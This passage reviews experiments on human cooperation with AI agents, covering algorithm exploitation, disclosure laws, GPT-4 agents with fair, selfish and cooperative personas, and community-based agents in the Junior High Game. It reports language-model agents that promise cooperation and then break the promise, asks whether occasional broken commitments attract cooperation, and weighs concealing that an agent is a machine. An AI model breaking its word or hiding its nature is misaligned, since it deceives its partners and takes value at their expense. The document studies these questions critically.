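The 2019 experiment recorded what people did but not what they expected their partner to do, so it cannot separate distrust from opportunism. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports both choices and predictions. In its nine experiments, nearly 2,000 people each played one game once, with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. In the first experiments, the researchers described the AI as a system being developed to reason much as humans do, and it cooperated as often as human players had in the same role.

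If distrust causes the machine penalty, people should expect less cooperation from an AI than from a person, and those who expect their partner to cooperate should treat both alike. If the cause is algorithm exploitation, where people take advantage of a cooperative machine more readily than of a cooperative person, they should expect equal cooperation from both but cooperate less with the AI.

The Trust game tests this most directly. The first player can either end the game, which leaves each player with 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves and none for the first player. The second player makes this choice knowing that the first has cooperated, and so has no reason to distrust them.

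| Game | Expected cooperation from a human / AI | Cooperated with a human / AI | Cooperated if they expected cooperation, human / AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% | 80% / 35% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% | 71% / 54% |
| Chicken | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% | 73% / 57% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% | 98% / 91% |

Second players expected slightly more cooperation from the AI than from a person, but they returned the AI's cooperation less than half as often. An AI first player that trusts the second player has a 34% chance of getting 70 points, or about 24 points on average, which is less than the 30 it would get by ending the game. A human first player who trusts gets about 53 on average. An agent that learned from these results would stop offering to cooperate, and both sides would lose the better deal.

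In the prisoner's dilemma, slightly fewer people expected cooperation from the AI, but this explains little of the gap in cooperation. Those who expected defection cooperated about 16% of the time with either kind of partner. If as many people had expected cooperation from the AI as from a person, and nothing else had changed, cooperation with the AI would have risen from 36% to only about 38%. Distrust is an even weaker explanation for the results in Chicken. A driver who expects the other to go straight should swerve, so distrust of machines should have made people cooperate with them more.

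People seem to exploit machines for gain rather than for the pleasure of beating them. Karpus and colleagues tested this with the Stag Hunt, in which two players who cooperated got 100 points each and a defector got 50 whatever the partner did. Defecting against a cooperative partner would give a player 50 fewer points but leave the partner with nothing. People rarely did this to human or machine partners, and the small difference in overall cooperation rates (86% versus 80%) could easily be chance. This exploitation also differs from how people usually treat outsiders, with whom they cooperate less because they expect less cooperation in return.

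The first player in the Trust game may only be hoping for 70 points, so taking advantage of that player is not quite the same as abusing a kindness. The researchers therefore designed a Reciprocity game in which the partner gives up a safe payoff with no prospect of gaining more. The participant then either splits four stars equally or keeps them all, with each star worth 50 cents. In groups of about 50 people each, 43% of those with a human partner split the stars, compared with 22% of those with an AI partner. Those who kept everything reported much less guilt when the partner was an AI.

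When a person exploits a real agent, its principal bears the loss, whereas taking points from a program that has no use for money has no obvious victim. In some follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. The effect was weaker in Chicken, where people had become more cooperative in general, possibly because these experiments ran during the COVID-19 pandemic.

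People may feel little sympathy for something as remote as an institution. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) varied what 1,198 people knew about who would receive the machine's earnings. People returned favours much more readily when they knew a human would get the money than when they knew nobody would. An agent buying an espresso machine for a café might therefore do better by mentioning the café's owner, although this experiment did not involve bargaining.

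### Guilt in Japan and the United States

Most of this evidence comes from Western countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions and similar payments. They compared the results with the choices of 604 Americans from the 2021 study, so the American result is not a new replication.

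| Cooperation rate | US, with a human | US, with an AI | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Japanese and American participants had similar expectations of the AI. Across both games, 57% of the Japanese and 63% of the Americans expected it to cooperate, a difference that could be due to chance. Their behaviour differed much more, at least in the Trust game.

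Participants also rated their emotions after the game from 0 to 6. Among those who had defected against a cooperative AI, the average guilt score was 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5. The Japanese participants felt about equally bad about exploiting either kind of partner. Guilt could explain why they exploited machines less, but the study cannot establish this. The scores come only from people who exploited their partner, so they leave out anyone who held back to avoid feeling guilty.

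Karpus and colleagues describe algorithm exploitation as absent in Japan, but their data don't support a claim that strong. When they combined the second players in the Trust game with the people who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, 61% of the Japanese participants cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. There is better evidence that Japanese participants exploited machines less than Americans did, and it comes mainly from the Trust game. Timing probably doesn't explain the difference between the countries. The Japanese sessions took place in mid-2021, during the pandemic, and most of the American ones apparently came before it, but pandemic-era follow-ups to the 2021 study still found exploitation in the Trust game.

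### When the label changes little

In other experiments, people hardly reacted to learning that they faced machines. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025) had 1,997 people in Britain play 11 rounds against 20 simple scripted programs. The instructions called these opponents "bots" for half of the participants and "players" for the others. As in the game of Chicken, cooperating paid more when most opponents defected, and defecting paid more when most cooperated. Whatever the participant did, the number of cooperating bots rose from about 10% of the group to 90%, increasing by at most one or two bots per round.

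The label changed people's beliefs about how their opponents chose, but the two groups' cooperation rates differed by only about one percentage point. The study was large enough to detect a 10% effect reliably. Some participants may have found the game confusing, because the researchers disguised its rules as a prisoner's dilemma with a bonus. About half of the participants still cooperated when 90% of the bots did, even though defecting clearly paid more.

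*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) similarly found, among 236 participants in small groups, that calling a bot an AI instead of a human changed average contributions to a common pot by less than 5 tokens, if at all. In each group, three people and one bot each received 100 tokens a round and decided how many to put into the pot. The computer multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four, so each token contributed returned only 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it but 1.5 to the group as a whole. Players saw the group's total contribution but not who had given what.

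Neither experiment gave people a single partner whose cooperation they could identify and exploit. In the group game, anyone who contributed less because of the AI would also have hurt two other people. The label may therefore matter most in one-to-one dealings, which include most negotiations. Mutzner and colleagues propose testing this directly by varying only what players can see of the machine's moves, but nobody has done so.

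### What people carry over to their next partner

Someone who gets used to taking advantage of a machine might treat the next person worse. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 4,171 American adults. Each participant first played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a program introduced as either a robot or another participant. The program always cooperated, always defected, played tit-for-tat or moved at random. Participants then played ten more rounds with a new partner, who was nearly always a real person.

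Because the programs behaved identically under both labels, any difference between the groups in the first phase came from how people reacted to the label. People cooperated less with a supposed robot than with a supposed person, and when the partner always cooperated, this gap widened as the rounds passed. Unexpectedly, they were more forgiving of a supposed robot that always defected than of a supposed person who did the same. Some may have been trying to coax the robot into cooperating, and others may have felt less insulted by its defections.

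The lower cooperation then carried over to the human partner. In the second experiment, having played with a supposed robot multiplied the odds of cooperating with the next person by 0.74. For someone who would otherwise have cooperated half the time, this is a drop to about 43%. The effect was larger in the first experiment, a factor of 0.48, but that experiment had two weaknesses. It paired people who had just had the same experience, which could reinforce the effect, and participants who had played with a robot were more likely to suspect that their human partner was also a robot. Harrell and Traeger paired people at random in the second experiment, and this difference in suspicion disappeared.

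The partner's conduct also affected how people treated their next partner. People who had played with a tit-for-tat program, whether they believed it was a robot or a person, cooperated more with their next partner than people whose first partner had moved at random. In the second experiment, this benefit faded by about the fifth round, while the harm from a partner who always defected appeared later and lasted.

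Harrell and Traeger attribute part of the robot's lingering effect to empathy. Before the game began, participants reported less empathy for a robot, and those who reported less empathy cooperated less with the next person. Adjusting for empathy moved the factor from 0.74 to 0.82, so empathy would account for only part of the effect even if the link is causal. The programs could not talk or adapt. Participants also met their human partner immediately afterwards, so the effect may not last until the next day, even though it lasted ten rounds in one sitting.

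### Whether to tell

These results give designers a reason not to disclose that an agent is a machine. An agent that passes as human can draw more cooperation, and both sides may earn more. In Harrell and Traeger's experiments, the robot label reduced cooperation with the next person, so concealment would have avoided that effect too. Concealment is also practical. Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy online without telling its opponents that it was a machine.

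But concealment deceives the partner, who may not share in the gain. An agent could also use the goodwill people show each other to get a better price at its partner's expense. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with machines should decide whether to accept such deception. They would have to agree to a general policy in advance, because a machine that asks permission to pass as human has already revealed what it is. The researchers compare this with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen. But they acknowledge that a screen makes hiring fairer as well as more efficient, whereas a hidden bot may gain efficiency by harming people's dignity. The musicians and the jury also know that the screen is there.

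Concealing that a partner is a machine could also damage cooperation between people. Karpus and colleagues warn that people who are never sure whether they are dealing with a human may start to treat humans as they treat machines. In Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt responded to the 2019 experiment with the hope that society would "default to a right to know in most situations", especially where an interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

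The law has since settled much of this for commercial agents in Europe. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). It requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. There is an exception for obvious cases, which the law firm William Fry describes as narrow. California's bot law, as it took effect in 2019, covers less. It forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale or to influence their vote, and a clear disclosure is enough to comply.

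An agent that has to disclose that it is an AI can still talk to its partner. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2, which they knew was an AI, than with another person. In the last three games, the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. No human pairs played without chat, so it is unclear whether talking removed a tendency to cooperate less with machines or whether there was no such tendency in this game to begin with. GPT-5.2 also punished defection for longer than people did, which made exploiting it less attractive than exploiting a partner in a one-shot game.

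People used different strategies with human and AI partners. With another person, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which fitted 40% of participants. With the AI, 40% fitted unconditional cooperation, compared with 15% when the partner was human. Partners defected so rarely that the two strategies are hard to tell apart, but nothing in this pattern suggests that people were looking for chances to exploit the AI. How an agent behaves matters as well as what it says. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, agents disclosed as AI drew as much cooperation as human partners only if they behaved fairly.

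## Fair, selfish and always-cooperative language-model agents

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, published in April 2026, Zhen Wang and colleagues gave one language model three personas and had people play a prisoner's dilemma with each. One persona cared about its partner, one cared only about itself, and the third valued fairness but put itself slightly first. Only the fair agents won as much cooperation from people as human partners did. Even the agents that cared about their partner, which always cooperated, won less. Unlike those agents, the fair ones sometimes broke their promises, so the study also raises the question of whether an occasional broken promise helps an agent win cooperation.

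### The game and the three personas

The researchers preregistered the experiment, filing their plans before they collected the data. It involved 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), gives the payoffs and the full prompts. Two players who cooperated got 70 points each, and two who defected got 40 each. If only one defected, that player got 80 and the other got 10. Defecting therefore earned a player 10 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperated and 30 more if the partner defected, so distrust was a stronger reason to defect than greed.

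Each participant played ten rounds with messages, each with a new anonymous partner. Before each choice, the two players sent each other two messages in their own words, but they did not have to do what they wrote. Half of the participants knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines". The others knew only that their partners could be either. Each half contained four groups of 144 people. One group played with other people, and the other three played with fair, cooperative and selfish agents, respectively.

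The agents ran on GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, and their prompts differed only in the description of the persona:

- **Cooperative:** maximise both players' payoffs, care about the partner's feelings, and assist the partner instead of competing.
- **Selfish:** maximise your own payoff and ignore the partner's payoff and feelings.
- **Fair:** maximise your own payoff, but also care about fairness and about both players' payoffs and feelings, giving your own more weight.

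Every agent then had to work through the payoffs step by step, decide which pair of moves it wanted, and write a message to persuade the partner. None of the prompts specified which move to choose or whether to keep an agreement.

These short descriptions produced very different strategies. In simulations without messages, fair agents cooperated 96% of the time with a program that always cooperated, but only 41% of the time with one that always defected. Cooperative agents cooperated at least 95% of the time with both programs, and selfish agents at most 5%. Only the fair agents responded much to how their partner behaved, and how strongly they responded depended on the model. When they could exchange messages with selfish agents, fair agents cooperated 77% of the time on GPT-4 and 49% on its successor GPT-4o, so the same prompt may produce a different strategy in a current model.

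### How much people cooperated

The researchers showed the cooperation rates only in a plot, but gave numbers for the differences between the groups. The table covers the participants who knew what their partners were. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Participants rated their partners' trustworthiness and intelligence from −3 to 3.

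| Partner | People's cooperation, compared with human partners | Effect size (d) | Trustworthiness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | – | −0.59 | 0.65 |
| Fair agent | 3.8 points lower | −0.11 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
| Cooperative agent | 16.9 points lower | −0.52 | 2.42 | −0.10 |
| Selfish agent | 26.5 points lower | −0.97 | −1.42 | 0.61 |

Cooperation with fair agents was not statistically different from cooperation with people, but the two may still have differed. The 95% confidence interval runs from 13 points lower with fair agents to 5 points higher.

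Participants rated the cooperative agents as by far the most trustworthy, but cooperated with them less than with other people, whose trustworthiness they rated below zero. This looks like the algorithm exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found in games without messages. A participant who cheated a cooperative agent gained only 10 points, worth 0.60 yuan, while the agent lost 60 points. Participants also considered the cooperative agents the least intelligent, perhaps because they were easy to exploit.

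An agent can attract more cooperation than another and still do worse for its principal. Suppose people cooperated with the cooperative agents 40% of the time. Based on the differences in the table, they would then cooperate with selfish agents about 30% of the time. An agent that always cooperated would average 34 points a round, while one that always defected would average 52. An agent that meets a new partner every round can do well by cheating, because the people it cheats never get the chance to refuse to deal with it again.

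The researchers assigned partners by session, and the sessions took place in different cities, which further weakens the comparison between the personas. According to the earlier version's list of sessions, among participants who knew what their partners were, those with fair agents were in Xi'an and everyone else was in Kunming. Participants in one of the two fair-agent sessions also had an average age of 25, compared with 19 to 22 in the other sessions. Some of the difference between fair and cooperative agents may therefore come from differences between the groups of students.

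The other half of the experiment helps a little, because its human and fair-agent groups were both in Xi'an. People there cooperated only 2.2 points less with fair agents than with humans. In the disclosed half, the human and cooperative-agent groups were both in Kunming, which makes the 16.9-point gap between them more credible. But the experiment never compared fair and cooperative agents in the same city.

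Without disclosure, the cooperative agents also did much better. People cooperated with them only 6.3 points less than with humans and 4.1 points less than with fair agents. Neither difference was statistically significant in the analysis that compared all four groups, but a separate test found a significant difference between cooperative agents and humans. Fair agents still matched humans in this setting, but the evidence that they do better than cooperative agents is much weaker, although the published paper describes its key results as unchanged. On average, participants could tell which partners were machines even without a label, so concealment alone may not explain the change.

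### Agreements made and broken

Cooperative agents said they would cooperate in every game, fair agents in 99.9% of games and selfish agents in 99.4%, compared with 83.3% for people. Fair agents and their partners agreed to cooperate in 87.5% of games. The published effect sizes imply a rate of about 80% for pairs of people, and for selfish and cooperative agents with their partners.

How often the agents kept their agreements depended heavily on their persona. If the cooperative agents broke essentially none, as the paper indicates, the effect sizes imply that fair agents broke about one in ten and selfish agents about seven in ten. The selfish agents evidently promised to cooperate because the promise was useful even if they didn't keep it. Wang and colleagues describe broken agreements as typical of the participants too.

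People kept more of their agreements with fair agents than with cooperative or selfish ones, but fewer than with other people, so the machine penalty remained in this respect. Overall cooperation with fair agents still came close to the human level, probably in part because those agents reached more agreements.

Experts in game theory read the reasoning that agents had written before breaking an agreement. Fair agents mainly wrote about the risk that the partner would defect and about avoiding an unequal result. Selfish agents mostly wrote that defecting would leave them better off whatever the partner did. These stated reasons may not be what determined the agents' choices.

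### Beliefs about what other people do

Wang and colleagues propose that fair agents succeed by establishing a descriptive norm, a belief about what most people in a group do. People often cooperate when they think others would do the same, even if nobody would punish them for defecting. After the game, participants estimated how often others in their group had cooperated, and earned 10 yuan for a correct estimate.

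Participants who had played with fair agents gave higher estimates than any other group, including people who had played with each other (d = 0.65). Those who had played with cooperative agents were split between thinking that other people had returned the agents' cooperation and thinking that other people had exploited it. Those who had played with selfish agents mostly expected defection.

These estimates predicted a participant's own cooperation better than any other questionnaire answer. Among people who had played with agents, ratings of the agent's intelligence and fairness also predicted cooperation, but ratings of its trustworthiness did not. Once the researchers controlled for all the answers, the fair and cooperative groups no longer differed significantly, which is consistent with these beliefs explaining the difference.

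But these beliefs do not explain why participants cooperated differently with machines and people. Participants who had played with cooperative agents gave about the same average estimates as those who had played with humans, yet they cooperated 17 points less. Those who had played with fair agents gave higher estimates than the human pairs but did not cooperate more. The same belief seems to lead to less cooperation when the partner is a machine.

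The direction of causation is also unclear. Participants gave their estimates after making all their choices, and people tend to assume that others behave as they do. Those who played with agents had never seen another participant make a choice, so they had little besides their own behavior and the agents' on which to base their estimates. Researchers could test the mechanism by telling participants beforehand how often earlier players had cooperated with the same agent, giving each group a different true figure from a different session.

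### Do occasional broken commitments help?

Wang and colleagues plotted each participant's cooperation against how often the agents broke their commitments, meaning that they said they would take an action and then did not. They fitted a curve to the data from all three personas. As broken commitments become more frequent, the fitted level of cooperation rises, then falls, and finally levels off. Based on the published coefficients, the peak is at about 18% of commitments broken. If the model is logistic, which is usual for such data, a person who would cooperate 40% of the time with an agent that kept all its commitments would cooperate about 46% of the time with one that broke 18% of them.

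This curve is weak evidence that breaking commitments causes people to cooperate. Nearly all the cooperative agents never broke a commitment, while most fair agents rarely did and most selfish agents often did. People cooperated most with the fair agents, less with the cooperative ones and least with the selfish ones, so a curve through all three groups would rise and fall whatever the reason for the differences. The personas also differed in the messages they wrote, how often they reached agreements and how intelligent they seemed, and their partners were students in different cities.

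Even within one persona, the agents' choices were not random. Each agent saw its partner's messages and the results of its own earlier games before deciding whether to keep an agreement, so something in a conversation could have affected both the agent's choice and the person's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlations. They suggest that more frequent broken commitments made the agents seem more intelligent, but the correlation was only 0.11, so each accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other.

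The researchers' preferred explanation is that people respond well to partners who are willing to cooperate but withdraw when they expect nothing in return, as people often do themselves. This explanation does not require dishonesty to be useful in itself. In this game, both players promised to cooperate and then chose at the same time, so an agent that changed its mind could protect itself only by breaking its promise. In most real negotiations, it could instead ask for a deposit, deliver in stages or decline the deal.

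Broken commitments would also do harm even if the curve did show cause and effect. When an agent always keeps its word and the person cooperates 40% of the time, the game's payoffs give the agent an average of 34 points a round and the person 76. If the agent broke 18% of its commitments and the person's cooperation rose to 46%, the agent would average about 41 points and the person about 67, assuming that their choices were otherwise independent. The agent would be claiming value, gaining 7 points while its partner lost 9, and the total would fall slightly, so its cooperative competence would not have improved.

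Agents could also cheat without the usual consequences, since nobody met the same partner twice. Participants could still learn how these agents behaved, because all ten of their partners used the same model and persona. Someone who met cooperative agents could discover within a few rounds that exploiting them was safe.

### Making broken commitments random

An experiment could isolate the effect of broken agreements by using one persona for everyone and letting chance decide which agreements the agent keeps. The same model would write all the messages, with no information about whether the computer would later replace its move. Within each session, participants would be randomly assigned to agents that broke 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of their agreements. The instructions would have to warn everyone that agents might not keep their word. The main analysis would compare how people behaved in the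 rounds after their agent first broke an agreement with the behavior of people whose agents had kept every agreement up to that point.

Another group would play with an agent that kept every promise but made one only after its partner had. If people cooperated as much with this agent as with one that occasionally broke its word, the advantage would come from making cooperation conditional. Half of each group should keep the same partner for all ten rounds, to show whether any benefit lasts when the person can retaliate.

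The study would need about 400 people in each of the two groups being compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 percentage points, while Wang and colleagues had 144 people. This estimate assumes the same spread among participants as in the 2026 experiment.

### Playing repeatedly with the same agent

*People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models*, by Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, found that people cooperated more readily with a language model when they could communicate with it. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), people played repeated games with GPT-4, the model behind Wang's agents, and coordination improved when GPT-4 was prompted to reason about its partner first. *When Trust Collides* (2025) also used repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but its players could not talk before a game, so the agents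 had no promises to break.

The closest comparison is the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, in which people kept the same partner throughout each game. When they could chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 at least as readily as with each other. The model rarely defected first and was open about its strategy. When it could talk only before a game, 98% of its statements set out a recognisable rule, most often tit-for-tat, and 96% included a threat to punish defection.

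An agent can therefore get at least as much cooperation as a person does without habitually breaking its word. GPT-5.2 also didn't always cooperate, and often defected after its partner had done so. Wang's cooperative agents were just as reliable, but people exploited them, perhaps because the agents never responded to defection. The two experiments can't settle this because they differ in too many other ways, such as the model, the payoffs, the country and whether people kept the same partner.

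*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also provides indirect evidence, from a study in which people repeatedly consulted the same adviser, either a person or a language model. Trust in a language model with a mixed record fell over time, while trust in human advisers stayed flat. The models' persuasiveness also depended more on their track record than human advisers' did. The study concerned bad advice rather than broken promises, but if people judge machines more by their record, an agent that deals with the same partner again has more to lose by being unreliable.

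## Relationships and reputation in a group: the Junior High Game

S#, the talking algorithm, had only one partner to deal with. In a workplace or a market, people also deal with each other, and how an agent treats one of them affects what the rest do. Eight people form 28 pairs, and each person could belong to 127 different groups of two or more. An agent's time and money are limited, so investing in one relationship leaves less for the others. It also has to work out who is allied with whom, since a quarrel with one person may bring in that person's friends.

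Cooperation in pairs rests on direct reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped them, and tit-for-tat is the standard example. In a larger group, people can also practise indirect reciprocity by helping those who are known to have helped others. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of gossip among language-model agents, points out that this requires the group to keep assessing everyone's reputation and sharing the results. The simplest method, which the paper calls image scoring, gives a good reputation to anyone who helps and a bad one to anyone who refuses, even if they refused to help a known cheat. More elaborate rules avoid this problem by also considering the reputation of the person who was helped or refused.

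### The rules, and one round

*Fostering Collective Action in Complex Societies Using Community-Based Agents* (Skaggs, Richards and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Junior High Game to study such problems. Crandall, who led the work on S#, is a co-author. Each player tries to become as popular as possible. In every round, each player has twice as many tokens as there are players, and can keep them, give them to others or use them to take popularity from others. A popular player's tokens have a larger effect.

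Unless a player hits the floor of zero, the game's equations reduce to a simple update:

new popularity = 0.8 × old popularity + 0.2 × (0.95K + 1.3G + T − L)

K is the share of tokens that the player kept, multiplied by the player's own popularity. G adds up the shares that others gave the player, each multiplied by the giver's popularity. T is what the player took from others, and L is what others took from the player. An attack on someone who kept no tokens takes 1.6 times the share of tokens used, multiplied by the attacker's popularity. Kept tokens work as a shield, which reduces the 1.6 to

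1.6 × (1 − D/A)

where D is the share that the target kept times the target's popularity, and A is the combined strength of everyone attacking that target, calculated in the same way. If D is at least as large as A, the attack does nothing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each start with a popularity of 100 and six tokens. Ana and Ben give each other all six of their tokens, while Cal uses all six to take from Ben.

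| Player | Calculation | New popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 + 0.2 × 130 | 106 |
| Ben | 80 + 0.2 × (130 − 160) | 74 |
| Cal | 80 + 0.2 × 160 | 112 |

If all three had shared their tokens equally with each other, each would have reached 106. Cal did better than that by attacking Ben, who ended up with less. Ben could have protected himself by keeping three tokens, which would have left him at 99.5 and Cal at 96. But his friend Ana would then have received only half as much from him and dropped to 93.

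Punishing Cal also weakens the attackers. Suppose Cal expects retaliation and keeps all six tokens in the second round. Ana can't overcome Cal's defense alone, because her strength of 106 is less than Cal's 112. If Ana and Ben attack together, with a combined strength of 180, Cal drops to 89 instead of 111. But Ana ends the round at 98 and Ben at 68, whereas they would have reached 104 and 87 by continuing to trade. Both would benefit later from a weaker Cal, but each would rather someone else attacked.

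Each player sees only the tokens they give or receive, but the game shows everyone how much each player has raised or lowered every other player's popularity, with older exchanges counting for less. A reputation for generosity or aggression is therefore largely public.

In one game among seven experienced people, the players began by giving tokens almost at random, and by round 9 they had split into a group of four and a group of three. In round 13, a member of the smaller group attacked someone in the larger one, who retaliated with the help of friends. By round 17, the smaller group was powerless. The larger group then fell out when one member began keeping most of their own tokens. All seven players could have become popular by giving equally to each other throughout.

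### How a community-based agent picks its friends

Skaggs and colleagues built an agent called Community-Aware Behavior (CAB), whose main decision is which group to choose. It repeats three steps in every round.

CAB first identifies groups of players using the Louvain method, a standard algorithm that moves individuals between groups as long as this increases modularity. Modularity measures how much stronger the ties within groups are than would be expected by chance. Since players can harm as well as help each other, CAB calculates modularity separately for positive and negative influence and combines the two.

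Next, the agent decides which group it would like to be in. It considers joining another group, adding or dropping one member of its current group, or merging that group with another. It scores each possible group from 0 to 1 on five attributes: modularity, how close the group's strength is to what the agent wants, how prominent the agent would be in it, how much its members have given the agent, and how well they return each other's gifts. One version, with parameters set by hand, weights these attributes 100, 80, 50, 50 and 70. Suppose a powerful group of near-strangers scores 0.6, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, and a small group of old friends scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. The weighted totals are 206 and 243, so the agent stays with its friends.

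Finally, the agent sets aside some tokens for defence and considers attacking, whether to take revenge, to defend a friend or without provocation. It gives the rest to members of its chosen group, with more for those who have reciprocated, and keeps any left over.

Thirty parameters control these steps, and CAB uses different values for them depending on whether it is poor, middling or rich compared with the other players. Skaggs and colleagues set all 90 values by simulated evolution, starting with random agents and breeding from the most successful ones for 200 generations.

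### Good company, poor allies

Twenty-four experienced players then joined these agents in 18 games of eight players, with two, four or six agents in each. The players knew that about half of those they met would be bots, but not which ones, and their pay depended on their final popularity. The people finished slightly ahead of the agents on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The agents did less well, however, in games where people were the majority.

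| | Kept | Gave | Took |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16% | 76% | 8% |
| CAB agents | 37% | 63% | 0.1% |

The agents formed lasting trading relationships with people and each other, and people could not tell which players were agents. Games with more agents tended to end with higher average popularity and less inequality, probably because the agents hardly ever attacked anyone. The agents would look like excellent members of the group if judged only by average popularity.

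But the agents did not defend their friends. In one game, a person attacked another person who had two friends, one human and one agent. The human friend retaliated and the agent did not. To test how much this mattered, Skaggs and colleagues put eight agents in a game with two programs designed as thieves. The thieves recognise each other because both keep all their tokens in the first round, and they then attack the weakest remaining player together. The table shows average popularity after 30 rounds.

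| How the agents got their parameters | Agents | Thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved without thieves | 16 | 147 |
| Evolved with thieves | 72 | 65 |
| Set by hand to defend friends | 262 | 13 |
| Set by hand, then evolved without thieves | 9 | 145 |
| Set by hand, then evolved with thieves | 20 | 125 |

Agents that evolved alongside thieves learned to keep all their tokens, which protected them but ended trade. The hand-set agents did far better with the same algorithm. Evolution then removed this ability, even with thieves around, because it rewarded each agent for its own popularity, and an agent saves tokens by leaving the fighting to its friends. Ana or Ben would have saved tokens in the same way by leaving the other to deal with Cal.

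*Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies* (Kretchmer and Crandall, 2026) changed who the agents trained with. Agents that evolved in games with random members of the population and two thieves ended their test games against thieves at 81. Agents that evolved alongside copies of themselves reached 149, because they kept far fewer tokens and traded more. An agent that defends others gets the same protection back if the others share its parameters. Letting the agents exchange simple messages, such as accusations and announcements of whom they would attack, raised the result to 181. Adding a "fear" of strong or aggressive groups made little difference. The thieves ended close to zero under every kind of training. For the original training method, this is a better result than the 2024 paper reported.

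### Fitting the agents to human play

An agent that evolves among other programs may learn habits that don't suit people. Skaggs and Crandall (2025), in *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics*, therefore fitted agents to records of human play. They had 66 games, 47 of them with only human players. They set aside 15 of those for testing and trained on the rest, which contained 335 records. Each record covered one person's play in one game and averaged about 25 rounds.

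Skaggs and Crandall compared two models of how people play. In one, people return what others did to them in the previous round, as in tit-for-tat. In the other, they think in groups, as CAB does. The researchers fitted each model in two ways, once with the single set of parameters that best matched everyone's choices and once with a pool of 100 sets that together covered the range of players. To build the pool, they started with random sets and identified which ones came closest to each person's choices. They then kept a small selection that covered everybody, bred new sets to fill the remaining places, and repeated the process.

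The researchers then filled simulated games with each kind of agent and compared the resulting societies with the 15 human test games on eleven measures, including inequality, reciprocity and how sharply players split into camps. The distance in the table combines all eleven measures, and a lower distance means a closer match to the human games.

| Society | Distance from people | Gave / kept / took |
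|---|---|---|
| People | – | 75% / 19% / 6% |
| CAB, fitted to the range of players | 3.4 | 74% / 19% / 7% |
| CAB, evolved without human data | 7.1 | 95% / 5% / 0% |
| Tit-for-tat, fitted to the range of players | 7.7 | 70% / 15% / 15% |
| CAB, fitted to the average | 9.2 | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| Tit-for-tat, fitted to the average | 11.6 | 97% / 3% / 0% |
| Random choices | 18.8 | 72% / 24% / 4% |

CAB behaved less like people when it was fitted to the average player than when it used no human data. Attacks are rare and people aim them at different targets, so the best single guess about a person's next move is probably that they will give. A society made up only of average players therefore has no aggression. The random players gave, kept and took in roughly the same proportions as people but were the least like them, so whom players help or attack evidently matters more than how much they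 do so overall.

Only the best model was statistically indistinguishable from people (p = 0.486). About half of all human groups would be expected to lie at least that far from the human average. The model is a good match for a whole society, but this test doesn't measure how well it predicts a particular person's next move. The agents also changed their allocations less from round to round than people did.

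Eight experienced players then took part in eight games, each with four people and four of these agents, and guessed afterwards which of the other players were human. They were right 56.7% of the time. Skaggs and Crandall compare this with a chance rate of 57.1%, which is what a player would score by labelling all seven others as agents. A player who knew that three of the seven were human and picked three at random would be right 51% of the time. The participants may have noticed some difference between the people and the agents, but with 224 guesses from eight people, the difference from 51% could still be chance.

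The human-like agents also had human vices. Kretchmer and Crandall mixed them with agents that had evolved alongside copies of themselves. Without messages, the human-like agents finished at 321 on average and the evolved agents at 200, partly because in some games a few human-like agents grew powerful and then turned on everyone else. When the evolved agents could send messages, the averages were 244 for the human-like agents and 230 for the evolved ones. The evolved agents had learned to deal with thieves who attack from the start, but not with trading partners who become dangerous later.

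### What a good memory is worth

In *Revisiting the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Societies*, Skaggs and Crandall (2026) varied how much players in simulated games could see. Strategies that did well spread through the population. When players saw only what the group did as a whole, cooperation collapsed and the winning strategy was to keep everything. When they could remember how each partner had treated them, direct reciprocity made cooperation stable, but "parasites", which attack one weak player after another, still settled at 30–40% of the population.

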